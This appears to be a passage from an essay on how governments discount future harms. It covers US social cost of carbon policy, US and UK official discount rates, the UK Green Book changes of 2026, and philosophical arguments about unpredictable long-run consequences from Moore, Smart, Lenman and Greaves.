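Whether damage abroad is counted matters a great deal for carbon dioxide, because a tonne emitted in Texas warms the whole planet. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner* recounts that the Obama administration counted damage worldwide for that reason, despite the 2003 circular.

National self-interest can also support counting consequences worldwide. Suppose each of ten equal countries can gain 5 units from an activity that does 1 unit of damage to every country, itself included. If each counts only the damage to itself, all ten go ahead, and each gains 5 but loses 10.

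*Advice on guidance*, a peer review of the 2023 draft of the circular, accepts part of this reasoning. The reviewer agrees that using a worldwide figure might make international agreements more likely, but considers the benefit uncertain because other countries might not agree or comply. The reviewer therefore thinks the main analysis should cover people within US borders. This is a reasonable account of whom a government answers to, but it doesn't show that harm to foreigners matters less. The argument is also much weaker when a government causes the harm than when it fails to prevent it.

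Current US policy goes further by limiting any consideration of greenhouse gases to domestic effects, unless an analysis of effects abroad is required. Under the White House memo that sets this limit, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, May 2025), agencies are also expected to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great. Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this ended the use of a Biden-era figure of $190 per ton.

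Clark lists the choice of discount rate among the uncertainties. But leaving the damage out gives the same total as setting it to zero, whatever the discount rate.

### Official rates in late 2026

For other regulations, the 2003 circular sets two default rates, 3% and 7%, which stand for the returns that consumers and investors give up. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that version also had long-term rates, which fell to 1.1% for effects from 2164 onwards. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft, dates its withdrawal to January 2025, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that Executive Order 14192 brought the 2003 version back. The National Academies had criticised the 2003 version in 2017 for not dealing adequately with long periods or with uncertainty about the rate,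 the problem Weitzman had analysed.

The White House uses only a 7% discount rate in its accounts of deregulation. In OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins in 2025 and $163 million if it begins in 2027. The Office of Management and Budget's *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (2026) gives different rates for leases and cost-effectiveness studies, but these don't apply to regulation.

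Britain changed how it discounts future costs and benefits on 28 October 2026, according to the update history of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's manual for appraising projects. The headline discount rate fell from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). The old rate was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. It was lower for effects more than 30 years away, and lower again beyond 75 years, because the long-run values of these components are uncertain.

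For the new rate, Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5%. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points because severe economic disasters, though unlikely, make safe savings more valuable. The result is 1.875%. After comparing it with government bond yields and other evidence, they settled on 2% and added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. Programmes that pay off most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, would be discounted at 1.5% for the first 30 years.

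The table compares these rules. The last row is the schedule Freeman and Groom recommended, whose first step is the new 3% headline rate.

| Rule | Rate | Weight today of a harm of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular, lower default | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 2003 circular, higher default | 7% | 1,150 |
| US, 2023 circular (withdrawn) | 2%, then falling | more than 138,000 |
| UK until October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | 51,000 |
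| UK, recommended in June 2026 | 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | 78,000 |

Pure time preference (δ) remained in dispute during the review. The research centre CETEx recommended setting it to zero, because any higher value favours the present generation, which is hard to justify morally. The old guidance partly reflected this view by requiring officials to repeat the calculation with δ = 0 for projects that last more than 50 years. This raised the weight of a harm in 100 years from about 5% to 8%.

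Freeman and Groom advised dropping that second calculation. They want officials to publish the undiscounted effects year by year so that ministers can openly discuss fairness between generations. They also want a separate welfare analysis for effects more than 125 years away. According to York, ministers accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

### Consequences that nobody can predict

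Analysts can apply an official discount schedule only to effects they can estimate. No one can predict most effects of most actions, but some philosophers have argued that this does no harm. G. E. Moore suggested in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that an action's effects spread out over time until they make only trifling differences. In 1973, J. J. C. Smart compared them to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which soon die away. If Moore and Smart are right, someone who considers only near effects will usually choose correctly without a discount rate.

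James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that the effects of small acts can grow over time rather than fade. Small acts can change who comes to exist, since a delay of a few minutes may lead a couple to conceive a different child. If that child and each descendant have two children, and no lines of descent merge, the tenth generation contains about 1,000 different people. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

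A defender of Smart can still argue that unpredictable effects cancel out, but this is true only on average. Suppose an act has a known benefit of 1 and 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected total of the later effects is 0, so the act is worth doing. But their actual total typically differs from 0 by about 100, and the act does net harm almost half the time.

Lenman doubts that even the forecast helps much. He imagines planning a huge military landing when the only known difference between two plans is that one will lead to a dog breaking its leg. Sparing the dog is a reason to choose the other plan, but it seems an absurdly weak one when the plans' other consequences are unknown.

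In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that Lenman's worry is manageable in cases like the changed conception. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do so too, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. It is reasonable to treat these possibilities as cancelling out and act on the known benefit.

She is more troubled by cases where there are real reasons on both sides. Paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects population growth, schooling and politics for generations. Some arguments about those effects suggest large benefits and others suggest large harms, and nothing guarantees that they balance. A discount rate would remove the problem from the calculation by shrinking the effects, without showing whether they were good or bad.

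Unpredictability is also no reason to ignore a late effect when we know whether it will be good or bad. If engineers expect a waste container to corrode through in about 1,000 years and poison a river, they have good reason to expect the leak to do more harm than good, even if they have no idea who will be living there.
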